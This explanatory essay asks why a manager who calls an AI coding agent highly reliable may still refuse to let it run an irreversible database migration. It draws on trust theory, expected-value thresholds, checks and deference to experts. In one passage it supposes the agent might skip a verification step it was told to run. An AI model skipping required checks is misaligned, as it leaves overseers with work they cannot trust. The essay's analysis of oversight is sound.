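# Why people confident in an agent's reliability may still not trust it with a particular task

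## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome matters and is uncertain. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have mostly studied trust between people, but since the 1970s researchers have also studied people's trust in automatic systems. Trust often follows from a good opinion of someone's reliability. But people also withhold particular tasks from colleagues or machines they sincerely call reliable, and some of these people cannot explain why.

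Suppose a software company uses an AI coding agent, a system that writes and changes code by itself once someone describes the job. The agent has made 1,000 changes to the company's software. Engineers reviewed each one before it went into use, found 980 sound and sent 20 back. The manager responsible sincerely calls the agent highly reliable. The company must now migrate its customer database, which means copying every record into a new structure, converting it on the way and deleting the old copy. Nobody can undo the work after the deletion. The agent could run the migration overnight, but the manager will not let it. When a colleague asks why, she says that a mistake would be serious, then adds that this is not quite the reason, but she doesn't give another.

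A supervisor at an engineering firm is in much the same position. Over six years he has checked several hundred of one technician's reports and found a mistake in perhaps one in fifty. He tells anyone who asks that she is the most dependable person in the department. Now the firm's largest customer is unhappy about a late delivery, and someone has to call and explain. The technician understands the cause of the delay better than anyone else, but a clumsy call could lose the account for good. The supervisor makes the call himself. When the technician asks why, he mentions the size of the account, but he knows that isn't the whole reason.

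Either refusal could be sensible or mistaken, and both too much trust and too little can do harm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

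### Trusting someone to do something

The manager and the supervisor need not be contradicting themselves, because "trust" is usually short for something longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". The philosopher Annette Baier wrote instead of trusting someone with a valued thing, and others write of trusting someone within a domain. In each version, a full statement of trust specifies who trusts, whom they trust, and with what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you would trust to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) make the same point about the workplace in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, where they argue that the question "Do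 you trust them?" should prompt another, "trust them to do what?"

"The agent is highly reliable" leaves the third place, the task, empty. It summarizes how the agent does across many kinds of task, while "I trust it with the migration" is about one task. The manager can therefore accept the first statement and reject the second. Her position would be hard to defend only if she believed that the agent would do this migration well and that nothing else counted against handing it over, but still thought she should keep it back.

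Most philosophers treat the three-place form as basic and define plain "A trusts B" in terms of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. Paul Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, since hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular thing. If trust in the whole person comes first, the supervisor's refusal over one telephone call may be a sign that he never trusted the technician herself and only thought highly of her reports. On the majority view, the refusal is not evidence of this.

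### Confidence, reliance, trust on a task, delegation

Everyday speech uses these words almost interchangeably, and the puzzle disappears from view if they run together.

Reliability is a fact about the trustee, the person or system in question, namely how often it succeeds at a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The agent's reliability on ordinary code changes is probably close to 98 per cent. Its reliability on database migrations is a separate number, which nobody at the company has observed. Confidence is the considered estimate of the trustee's reliability that the trustor, the person who trusts or holds back, can state and defend. The manager can defend hers with the list of 1,000 changes.

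Reliance means acting on the supposition that the trustee will succeed, whatever one feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this from Holton, who says that relying on an event requires planning around the supposition that it will happen. A person may rely on something she doubts, for instance because she has no alternative.

Trust on a task is the willingness to leave that task to the trustee without checking or hedging. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Delegation is handing over a task together with the decisions within it. The manager delegates if she has the agent run a migration plan and decide what to do with four thousand records that do not fit the new structure. If the agent only drafts the plan and she decides whether to run it, she has taken advice.

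The figure of 98 per cent doesn't show that an engineer read every change the coding agent made before it went into use. The company relied on the agent to produce drafts and on its engineers to catch the bad ones. So the manager has never had to trust the agent with a task in the sense just given, and the migration would be the first.

### Willingness, attitude and act

The definition of trust most widely used by psychologists comes from Mayer and colleagues, who define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do some particular thing that matters to the trustor, and must hold whether or not she can monitor or control him. Their definition is close to an earlier one by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who held that we trust someone when we think it likely enough that he will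 act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, for us to consider cooperating with him. Mayer and colleagues add vulnerability, meaning that the trustor has something to lose and accepts that she may lose it.

The addition matters because a person can predict someone's behaviour with high probability and still be unwilling to take a risk. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, and his staff keep bad news from him for that reason. Mayer and colleagues base trust on the trustor's general readiness to trust and on three qualities the trustor perceives in the trustee: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the trustor) and integrity (keeping to principles the trustor accepts). A list of 980 sound code changes is good evidence of ability at writing code. It is much less clear what the list shows about benevolence or integrity, or whether those qualities apply to a coding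 agent at all.

They also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. A supervisor who is willing to give an employee an important account risks nothing until he hands it over, when he becomes exposed to the consequences if the employee mishandles it. They treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk. A case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this plausible. A person who trusts another to drive straight home, and then secretly follows in a second car to make sure, no longer seems to be trusting him. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car seems different, and leaves the trust intact. It is hard to say exactly where checking begins to displace trust.

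Lee and See distinguish trust from action more sharply than Mayer and colleagues do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help achieve a person's goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They use a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system form the basis of an attitude towards it, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which puts it one step later, at the intention.

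Distinguishing trust from reliance is useful in practice because other factors also affect whether people rely on an agent. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she uses it. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An observer can therefore tell from the manager's refusal only that she is not relying on the agent for the migration, not whether she also lacks trust in it.

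Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" here. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe the view that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot genuinely trust it, because it lacks the motives that trust between people presupposes. They reply that people treat such systems as things to trust anyway. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding shows how people speak and does not answer the philosophical objection, but it is reason enough to describe the manager's state of mind in terms of trust.

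### A different line between confidence and trust

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first published in 1988, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) draws a distinction that helps clarify the two refusals. He uses "confidence" to mean expecting things to go well without thinking about any alternative, rather than making a considered estimate. People have this confidence when they go out in the morning without a weapon and assume that cars will stay on the road. Trust involves a choice. Parents who leave a babysitter alone in the apartment could have stayed at home, and they will regret their choice if the evening goes badly. Luhmann adds that trust arises only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, he thinks, the choice is an ordinary calculation within acceptable risks.

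Luhmann insists that the difference between confidence and trust is whether a disappointment would depend on one's own earlier decision, not how probable it is. By the thousandth reviewed change, the manager may well have stopped thinking of the agent's work as something she chooses to accept, which is confidence in Luhmann's sense. The migration would force her to choose again, and she would be responsible for the choice. That could make a difference to her even if the odds of disappointment were identical.

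Adams (2005) distinguishes the two words differently again in *Trust vs. Confidence*, a paper for the Canadian defence department's research agency. Adams uses confidence for a narrow judgement about one specific event, based on past frequencies, and trust for a broad judgement about another party's character and intentions. In the case of the coding agent, the manager's good opinion is the broad judgement, and the trust she withholds concerns a single task. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which meaning each author intends.

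### Four places where the gap can open

A person who says "I think it is reliable, but I don't trust it with this" may be reporting any of several things.

The manager's general estimate may not carry over to this task. Perhaps none of the 1,000 changes deleted any customer data. If a colleague asked her for a figure on migrations, she might say 85 per cent or give no figure. Mayer and colleagues describe a gifted technician whom others trust with analysis but not with contacting an important customer, for which he may have little aptitude or training. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the capabilities of each part of a system separately, and they report that people's general trust does not seem to be reliably related to their specific trust. If this is the manager's situation, her opinions are consistent, and a few dozen successful migrations on test copies of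 the database might be all the evidence she needs.

The gap may instead lie between the estimate and the decision. Suppose the manager gives the agent a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at the migration too. She can still refuse to rely on it, because the decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do. That harm affects her threshold, the lowest probability of success at which relying on the agent is worth the risk. She can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the agent's chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who does without a colleague's help because the colleague is terribly busy, which isn't distrust. Similarly, the manager might want to give the migration to a junior engineer who needs the practice. A full backup would make the work reversible, so it should change her mind if she refused because of the harm a failure could do, but not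 if she refused so that the junior engineer could practise.

Belief, however firm, may also fall short of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-running disagreement about how the two are related. On doxastic accounts, trusting someone to do something involves a belief about him, which in the simplest version is the belief that he will do it. Non-doxastic accounts deny that such a belief is necessary and require some other attitude, such as optimism about his goodwill. On a non-doxastic account, the manager could be sure of the agent, be content with the stakes, and still not trust it. It is less obvious what that would mean for the migration, since people rely on alarm clocks every night with no such attitude towards them.

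Last, what a person sincerely says she believes may differ from how she responds. The manager may conclude that the agent should run the migration, then balk when it is time to start. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word "alief" for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with belief in this way. Everett and colleagues note that people form impressions of one another from slight cues, often automatically, and do the same with AI systems. They also describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it, and others who call a system untrustworthy but follow it anyway. These mismatches at most suggest a conflict between belief and automatic response, because anxiety about new technology or a high perceived risk could also keep people from using a system they say they trust.

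Any of these gaps could leave the manager unable to say what stops her. She may have noticed, without putting it into words, that a migration is unlike anything on the list. She may be weighing a downside she has never spelled out, or she may lack an attitude she cannot name. We would least expect her to have an explanation if her response were automatic.

There are four competing explanations for such refusals. The manager may have calculated that the agent's chance of success is too low given the stakes. Trust may include something beyond belief in reliability, which a record of successes can't supply by itself. The manager may be reacting automatically, in a way that conflicts with what she believes. Or she may have reasons for keeping the task that are unrelated to whether the agent would succeed.

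## The view that withholding trust is a calculation about stakes and odds

The simplest explanation is that the manager and the supervisor have each weighed, perhaps without noticing, what there is to gain by handing the task over, what there is to lose, and how likely each outcome is. A high opinion of the trustee settles only how likely the outcomes are, so they can consistently hold that opinion and still keep the task. Sociologists and economists who explain social life by individual choices among costs and benefits have developed this view in the most detail. According to its strong form, a person's odds and stakes fully explain why she trusts or holds back.

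### Trust as a bet

Gambetta defines trust as a particular level of the subjective probability with which one agent expects another to perform a particular action (quoted in Cohen, 2014, *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*). The probability is subjective because it measures the trustor's own expectation, which may not match any observed frequency. Gambetta requires it to be high enough for us to consider cooperating, but doesn't specify how high that is.

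The sociologist James Coleman develops this view in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from 1981–82. His main example comes from a book about London's merchant bankers. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the bank Hambros. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired his ship and would not release it without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend in dock would cost him at least £20,000. The manager of the Norwegian department sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, which confirmed within three minutes that the yard had its money. Nobody signed a contract, so Hambros relied only on the shipowner's intention to repay and the manager's belief that he was honest and solvent.

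Coleman thinks the manager was like someone deciding whether to place a bet. He had to consider how much he might lose, how much he might win and the chance of winning, and "these and only these are the relevant elements". The three are rarely known equally well. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer takes his hay baler to a stranger's field before the rain comes and asks only for the cost of the gasoline. He knows roughly what he might lose, an afternoon's work. His possible gain, help from the stranger at some later date, is much vaguer. Coleman says the chance of winning is often the least known of the three.

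Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, asks where that probability comes from. He objects to accounts that base trust on an objective assessment of risks and benefits, because a person can choose only on the basis of what she happens to know. A long relationship is only one source of such knowledge. On this view, trust is an estimate that changes with the evidence, and two sensible people with different histories will reach different estimates. Hardin notes that bad experience may lower a person's trust and so make her miss opportunities for mutual gain. She may also miss the chance to find out that her estimate was too low.

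Some philosophers recommend what Hardin describes. The main thesis of the book that opens with the chapter *The Value of Trust* is that people should normally base their trust on evidence, so that they trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. The evidence has to concern the occasion as well as the person, because the wrong incentives can make even a trustworthy person let us down. Furlong cites this reason from the economist Partha Dasgupta in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*.

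### The threshold

Coleman's bet leads to a simple rule. Let G be what the trustor gains if the trustee succeeds, L what she loses if the trustee fails, and p the probability of success, with gains and losses both measured against leaving the task undone. If she relies on the trustee, the average result she can expect is

pG − (1 − p)L

and relying is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

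p > L / (G + L)

Coleman writes the same condition in terms of odds and says the bettor should bet when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. Both versions assume someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake, as Coleman notes.

Suppose the manager gives the coding agent a 98 per cent chance of success at any task she might assign it. A routine software change saves $1,000 of engineers' time if it works and costs $4,000 to repair if it doesn't. The threshold for letting the agent proceed is therefore 4,000/5,000, or 80 per cent. The agent is well above that, and each change has an expected value of $980 − $80 = $900. The database migration would also save $1,000, but a failure would destroy customer records and cost $500,000. That raises the threshold to 500,000/501,000, or about 99.8 per cent, and the expected value of letting the agent proceed is $980 − $10,000, a loss of about $9,000.

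The manager expects the agent to fail one time in fifty, both on routine changes and on the migration. Under the rule, she can accept one failure in five on routine changes but only about one in 500 on the migration. She can therefore truthfully call the agent highly reliable and still refuse to let it run the migration, and no hidden doubt about the agent is needed to explain her refusal.

This also suggests why she found it hard to give a reason. She said that a mistake would be serious, which is correct but sounds incomplete, because a mistake in a routine change might be fairly serious too. She didn't say that 98 per cent is nowhere near good enough here, and few people have a feel for the difference between 98 per cent and 99.8. A person can respond sensibly to stakes without being able to work out the arithmetic that would justify the response.

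A complete backup would reduce the loss in a failed migration from 5,000 to 40, for a wasted night and a restoration, and so bring the threshold back to 0.80. The manager should then hand over the migration, even though her opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

Coleman's banker treats the shipowner's choices as part of the odds of his bet. A similar rule applies when the other party is also deciding whether to cooperate. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025), a game theory paper, models players who do not know whether a partner is honest or what the partner believes about them. In any equilibrium where all players follow the same strategy, a strategic player cooperates only if she thinks the probability that her partner is honest is above a cutoff. The cutoff rises with how much she would lose if the partner let her down.

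### What a check is worth

The manager's choice is wider than handing over the migration or refusing it. Suppose an engineer could compare the old and new records before the agent deletes anything. The comparison costs 3 units and catches 95 per cent of failures before they do harm. A failure the engineer catches costs nothing more, except that the migration doesn't happen that night. The expected value is then

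(0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 0.05 × 5,000) − 3 = 9.8 − 5 − 3 = 1.8

So relying on the agent has a positive expected value with a check, but an expected loss of about 90 without one. The check lowers the threshold for the migration from 0.998 to about 0.973, which the agent narrowly exceeds. If the check caught 93 per cent of failures instead of 95, the expected value would be slightly negative again. A manager who delegates because there is a check therefore needs good estimates of both how often the agent fails and how many of those failures the check catches.

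The same check isn't worth making on a routine change. Unchecked failures cost an average of 0.8 units per change, so a check that removes 95 per cent of that loss saves 0.76 units but costs 3. It would be worth making only if the agent succeeded less than about 92 per cent of the time. If a review costs 3 units, the company's engineers reviewed too many of the 1,000 changes, unless the later reviews had some other use. The early reviews did, because the manager learned from them that the agent is right 98 per cent of the time.

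Powers (2025) bases a theory of trust on this kind of saving. In his game-theoretic model, players meet the same partner repeatedly and can give up some of their payoff to verify what the partner has done. Trust is a shortcut in which a player stops verifying once she has observed a threshold level of cooperation. By that standard, the manager could reasonably have begun to trust the agent with routine changes some time ago. She would keep checking the migration until she put its chance of success above 99.9 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a person who monitors closely can be said to trust at all, but the value of the check doesn't depend on the answer.

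Checks are one of several ways to change the calculation. Coleman's farmer drove his own baler on the stranger's field, which reduced the chance of damage to the machine. Coleman also describes intermediaries who help people trust each other when they otherwise would not. An adviser vouches for the trustee and risks only his reputation for good judgement. A guarantor, as Hambros was for the bank in Amsterdam, covers the loss if the trustee defaults. A company that has already used the agent for migrations could act as an adviser and change the manager's estimate of p. A supplier who agreed to pay for lost data would be a guarantor and reduce L.

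She could also look for more information. Coleman says a trustor does this to move her estimate of the probability as far as possible from the critical point, in either direction, so that she can be sure of deciding correctly. This is easy for routine changes, where her estimate of 0.98 is far above the critical point of 0.80. It is much harder for an unchecked migration, where the critical point is 0.998 and her evidence comes from another kind of task. How well that evidence carries over is a separate problem.

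### Comparison with doing the task oneself

The calculations above compare relying on the agent with leaving the task undone, but some tasks have to be done, such as migrating the company's database or telephoning the unhappy customer. In practice, the decision depends on whether the agent is a better choice than whoever else would do the work.

The economists Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) report a formula that accounts for the value of the alternative to trusting. Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren used it in experiments where one person decides whether to trust another with money. If the trustor receives G when the other honours her trust, B when he doesn't, and S for certain if she keeps the money, she should trust him when the probability that he honours her trust exceeds (S − B)/(G − B). With S at zero and B at −L, this is the earlier rule. If an engineer could make the routine change herself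 for a net benefit of 6 after the cost of her time, the agent's threshold would rise from 0.80 to 46/50, or 0.92. If her net benefit were 9.5, the threshold would be 0.99, and the manager should prefer the engineer even though the agent is as reliable as before and little is at stake.

For the migration, suppose the engineer has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The result depends on how much her time costs and on whether someone checks the work:

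| Who runs the migration | Expected value unchecked | Expected value checked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 98% chance of success | −90.2 | +1.8 |
| Engineer, 99.9%, whose time costs 3 | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| Engineer, 99.9%, whose time costs 6 | −1.0 | +0.7 |

If the engineer's time costs 3, the manager should give the engineer the migration and have the work checked, even though the manager considers the agent reliable and its checked work would be worth paying for. If the engineer's time costs 6, the manager should use the agent and have its work checked. The two options are equally good when the engineer's time costs about 5.

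The supervisor may be refusing to let the technician make the telephone call because of the same comparison. Suppose the account is worth 1,000 units, and he thinks the technician has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it and he has a 97 per cent chance. The difference is worth 20 units, which is probably more than an hour of his time. He need not expect her to do badly, and he understandably finds this awkward to tell her. The calculation is only as reliable as his estimate of himself, which he may never have checked against a record, as he has his estimate of her.

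### Williamson's case for dropping the word

If a calculation explains when people rely on one another, it is unclear what the idea of trust adds. The economist Oliver Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, concluded that in commerce it adds nothing. As Cohen sets out the argument, people are calculative, in Williamson's sense, when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take worthwhile precautions, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and pick the partner who offers the largest one. The manager with her table does all of this. Williamson thought the banker at Hambros did too, because he lent the money on the grounds that his bank knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of winning the shipowner's future business. In his view, bringing in trust as well "merely muddies the waters". He reserved the word for family, friends and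 lovers, who do not monitor one another, are inclined to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole instead of transaction by transaction.

Cohen thinks this argument applies more widely than Williamson applied it, to any definition that makes trust an expectation about someone plus an acceptance of risk. Cohen includes the definition from Mayer and colleagues, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The argument holds however the expectation arose. On Coleman's definition, a banker who had no financial information and relied on intuition would still have placed a bet.

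On Williamson's view, when the manager says "I don't trust it with the migration", she is loosely reporting a negative expected value. This wording could easily mislead a colleague, who might take it as a complaint about the agent and defend the agent by pointing to the 980 sound changes, when a backup is what would change the decision.

But this kind of calculation needs probabilities, and people often don't have them. *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too* makes this point against Williamson, whose trustor proceeds only when safeguards give the other party an incentive to behave, so that she is never really open to betrayal. The article distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which in economics usually means that the probabilities are unknown. Under uncertainty, a person can calculate carefully and still be vulnerable. The psychologist Joachim Krueger, with Grüning and Aizenberg,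 likewise describes trust between people as a decision under uncertainty, where people can do no better than rough estimates. For the unchecked migration, a rough estimate may be useless, because the decision would depend on whether the agent's chance of success is 99.7 or 99.9 per cent, and the manager cannot tell these apart.

The economic account assumes that people economize on information and that their probabilities reflect every belief relevant to a decision. But Furlong suggests that if some calculations are too hard for people even when they have the information, trust is better understood as a social norm that spares them the complexity.

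### Castelfranchi and Falcone's reply

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) concedes part of Williamson's case: if trust were only a subjective probability, we could do without the word. But the paper argues that the probability rests on beliefs about the trustee, and that trust consists of these beliefs. In its example, an anxious father learns that his daughter is going to walk home with a boy from school, whom his son knows. The father will ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will harm her, because he needs something to base an expectation on. Someone who has only the probability can't tell why a promise, a contract or some training should change it.

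In their model, the trustor's degree of trust is the product of three judgements: how sure she is that the trustee will have the opportunity to do the task, that he is able to do it, and that he will do it. If the trustee has goals and beliefs of his own, the third judgement is the product of how sure she is that he intends to do the task and how sure she is that he will persist. They assume that these judgements are independent.

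Two people can be equally likely to succeed at a task for different reasons. Suppose a supervisor is 80 per cent sure that a technician can handle a difficult customer, 99 per cent sure that she will make the call, and 99 per cent sure that nothing will get in her way. He is 99 per cent sure that a salesman could handle the customer and that nothing would get in his way, but only 80 per cent sure that he would bother to call. Multiplying the figures gives each about a 0.78 chance of success. But the supervisor would need to coach the technician, whereas he would need to give the salesman a reason to care or have someone make sure that he calls. Doubts about circumstances are a third kind. Castelfranchi and Falcone contrast "I completely trust him" but the task is impossible with a case where the task is easy but the person is doubtful. They claim that someone might delegate in one of these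 cases and not in the other, even if the overall chance of success were the same.

The manager might doubt the coding agent's competence, fearing that it will mishandle records in an old format. A rehearsal on a copy of the database would address that. If the manager fears that the agent will skip a slow verification step it was told to run, the doubt is closer to one about willingness. A successful rehearsal is less reassuring here, and the manager might do better to withhold permission to delete anything until the verification has finished.

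A defender of the calculation can accept nearly all of this. Breaking p into factors explains where it comes from and which precautions would raise it, but the manager still compares a probability with a threshold. Castelfranchi and Falcone also keep a threshold. They hold that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate is all or nothing, and they criticize the psychologist Morton Deutsch for confining trust to cases where the possible harm outweighs the benefit. Luhmann's definition has the same restriction. In the terms used here, it would confine trust to tasks with a threshold above one half, and it is hard to see what changes at that point, since even a small risk calls for some trust, though less than a greater one.

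Their treatment of risk departs further from the calculation. In their model the threshold is partly personal, so two people with the same beliefs and stakes can decide differently. A person can also have a limit on acceptable damage, and she will reject a possible loss above it however improbable the loss is and however much she stands to gain. Even with the check in place, the migration carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 units. A manager whose limit is below 5,000 will refuse, although the expected value is positive.

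Economists usually describe such a person as risk-averse, meaning that she gives large losses more weight than is proportional to their size. This works if she would accept some small chance of the loss, perhaps one in a million, but not if her limit is absolute. An absolute limit is difficult to live by. The manager presumably drives to work, at a small risk of losing far more than a database. She seems more likely to have a strong aversion to this kind of loss than a limit she applies everywhere, and the calculation can include a strong aversion.

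Castelfranchi and Falcone also think some cautious refusals are unreasonable. They say a trustor should stop collecting evidence about a trustee when the downsides of gathering more outweigh the benefits. Someone who keeps asking for tests after that point is being too cautious, even if each request sounds sensible.

### Refusals that survive the sum

Suppose the manager has gone through all of this and still doesn't want the agent to do the migration. The company has a complete backup that an engineer has tested, so a failed migration would cost 40 units. She agrees that the agent has a 98 per cent chance of success, that the threshold is 0.80, and that nobody else could do the work more cheaply. She isn't particularly afraid of losing 40 units.

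Someone who holds that trust is a calculation will suspect that she has left something out. Perhaps she doesn't believe the backup will work, or would not really bet at 98 per cent. Perhaps she would lose something she hasn't mentioned if the agent failed. These suspicions are reasonable, and much of the threshold rule's practical value is that it shows which figure to ask about. But if every refusal is taken to prove a hidden loss just large enough to explain it, no refusal could count against the view, and its prediction that a backup would change her mind could not be tested.

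In an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), participants were told the odds. Each could keep $5 or give it to another person for a chance of getting $10 back, knowing that the chance of meeting a trustworthy person was either 46 or 80 per cent. They also decided whether to stake $5 on a lottery that paid $10 at the same odds. Both risks break even at a 50 per cent chance, so someone who only calculates should treat the person and the lottery alike. But at 46 per cent, participants were more willing to take the risk with a person than with the lottery, and the difference between 46 and 80 per cent affected their lottery choices more than their decisions to trust.

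The experiment shows that people can decide differently in two choices with the same odds and stakes when one of them involves depending on somebody. In that case, the difference must come from something other than p, G and L. The experiment doesn't show that people hold back when the calculation favours delegating, because the participants, unlike the manager, erred on the side of trusting. The amounts of money were also small, and the trustees were people, not machines.

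## When it is rational to consult a better judge and keep the decision

So far the manager has supplied the probability that the threshold rule needs, but the coding agent may be a better judge of it. Before each change, the agent could report how likely it thinks the change is to work, and over time its figures might prove more accurate than hers. Even if she thinks the agent judges better than she does, she can have good reason to hear its figure and then decide herself whether the change goes ahead, rather than let the agent decide.

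*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out when someone should want an expert to decide on her behalf. It defines an expert as any source of probabilities that should influence one's own, including a better-informed person or a body of evidence. *Local Trust*, a post based on the paper, applies this account to experts on a single subject.

### Matching an expert's figure or following its direction

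An older group of principles, known as reflection, tells a person to adopt exactly the expert's estimate on learning what it is. If R is rain tomorrow and A is the probability a forecaster gives it, a listener reflects the forecaster when

P(R | A = t) = t

for every figure t the forecaster might give. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of David Lewis's Principal Principle. It says that, barring extraordinary evidence, someone who knows that the objective chance of an event is n should give the event a probability of n.

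Reflection fails when the expert doubts that she is the expert. Suppose an editor wants to adopt the opinions of the country's best forecaster, whoever that is. One candidate, Ana, gives herself only a 70 per cent chance of being the best. On the supposition that Ana is the best, the editor must be certain that she is. But reflection requires him to adopt all of Ana's opinions on that supposition, including her 70 per cent, and he can't do both. A common repair is to adopt the opinions Ana would have if she learned that she was the best. Dorst and colleagues reply that this is too weak, because someone could count as deferring to an expert they know to be wrong. In their example, the expert always gives an 80 per cent probability to whichever of two possibilities is false, so nobody would want that expert to place a bet for them.

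They therefore define deference by decisions. A person defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather have the expert's probabilities settle it than her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The gains and losses are still the person's own, and only the probabilities come from the expert. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. On learning that the expert's estimate is at or above some threshold, one's own estimate must be at or above it too, and likewise below. For rain, this means

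P(R | A ≥ t) ≥ t  and  P(R | A ≤ t) ≤ t

for every t. The listener has to end up on the same side of each threshold as the forecaster, but need not end up at the same figure.

In its full form, total trust covers every quantity that anyone could estimate, including the payoff of a choice. Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues describe a gamble with three possible outcomes, which pay 29, −3 or −13. A person trusts the expert in the required way about the probability of any outcome or combination of outcomes. But she expects to lose 0.26 on the gamble, while the expert will expect a gain and accept it, whatever opinions he turns out to have. This can happen because her probabilities are not an average of those the expert might have. So a manager could follow an agent's judgement about each possible fault in a migration and still be wrong to let it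 weigh all the faults together in one decision.

Hardly anyone deserves total trust on everything. Dorst and colleagues would defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Total trust can be restricted to one subject by applying the same condition only to quantities that depend on that subject. If an expert has no doubts about her own expertise, trusting her totally on everything amounts to reflecting her, but trusting her totally on one subject does not.

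### The forecaster and the rain capes

*Local Trust* illustrates the difference with a forecaster who is sometimes slightly overconfident. The version below changes the post's probabilities slightly and adds a hypothetical bet. Suppose a shopkeeper believes the following about the forecaster.

| Forecaster's figure for rain | Probability that she gives it | Probability of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
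| 100% | 1/20 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/4 | 70% |
| 25% | 7/12 | 30% |
| 0% | 7/60 | 0% |

Before hearing any forecast, the shopkeeper gives rain a probability of 0.05 + 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.40. She does not reflect the forecaster, because a forecast of 75 per cent raises her own probability only to 70 per cent. But she does totally trust the forecaster about rain. If she learns only that the forecast is at least 75 per cent, her probability becomes 0.225/0.30, or exactly 75 per cent. If she learns only that it is at most 25 per cent, her probability becomes 0.175/0.70, or exactly 25 per cent. The condition for total trust also holds at the other figures.

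Suppose the shopkeeper can order a box of rain capes for a street fair. The box costs $72, sells for $100 if it rains and is worthless if it doesn't. She gains $28 or loses $72, so the threshold for ordering is a 72 per cent chance of rain.

If the shopkeeper decides alone, her 40 per cent is far too low to justify ordering, so she makes nothing. If she lets the forecaster decide, the forecaster will order on a figure of 100 or 75 per cent. The days at 100 per cent contribute 0.05 × $28 = $1.40 on average. On the 75 per cent days, each order is worth 0.70 × $28 − 0.30 × $72 = −$2, which lowers the overall average by $0.50, to $0.90. If she hears the forecast and then decides for herself, she will order only when the forecaster is certain, and make $1.40 on average.

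The forecaster is a better judge of rain than the shopkeeper, who would rather let the forecaster decide than decide unaided. The shopkeeper still does best by listening to the forecaster and then making the decision herself. By her own estimates, this can't leave her worse off than handing over the decision, provided listening takes no time or money, because she could always do what the forecaster would have done.

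Total trust guarantees that letting the forecaster decide is at least as good as deciding unaided, whatever the prices. The forecaster orders when her figure is at or above the threshold. Total trust implies that the chance of rain on those days, taken together, is also at or above the threshold, so the orders do not lose money on average. On the other days the chance of rain is below the threshold, so the shopkeeper misses no profit on average by not ordering. This reasoning covers any single bet on rain. For subjects with more than two possible answers, Dorst and colleagues had shown only that a person willing to let the expert decide must totally trust her on the subject, and they conjectured that total trust is also enough to make a person willing to let her decide.

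Keeping the decision changes the shopkeeper's order only if her corrected figure and the forecaster's fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which must then be between 70 and 75 per cent or between 25 and 30. If her prices put the threshold anywhere else, she could let the forecaster decide and lose nothing. Even in this example, keeping the decision gains her only 50 cents, so if waiting for the forecast cost her a dollar in express delivery, she should let the forecaster decide.

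### More accurate on average

Someone who trusts an expert presumably expects the expert to be closer to the truth than they are. A common measure of closeness squares the gap between a probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. On this measure, the shopkeeper expects an average error of 0.24 from her own 40 per cent estimate of rain, 0.177 from the forecaster, and 0.175 from herself after hearing the forecast, so nearly all the improvement comes from the forecaster.

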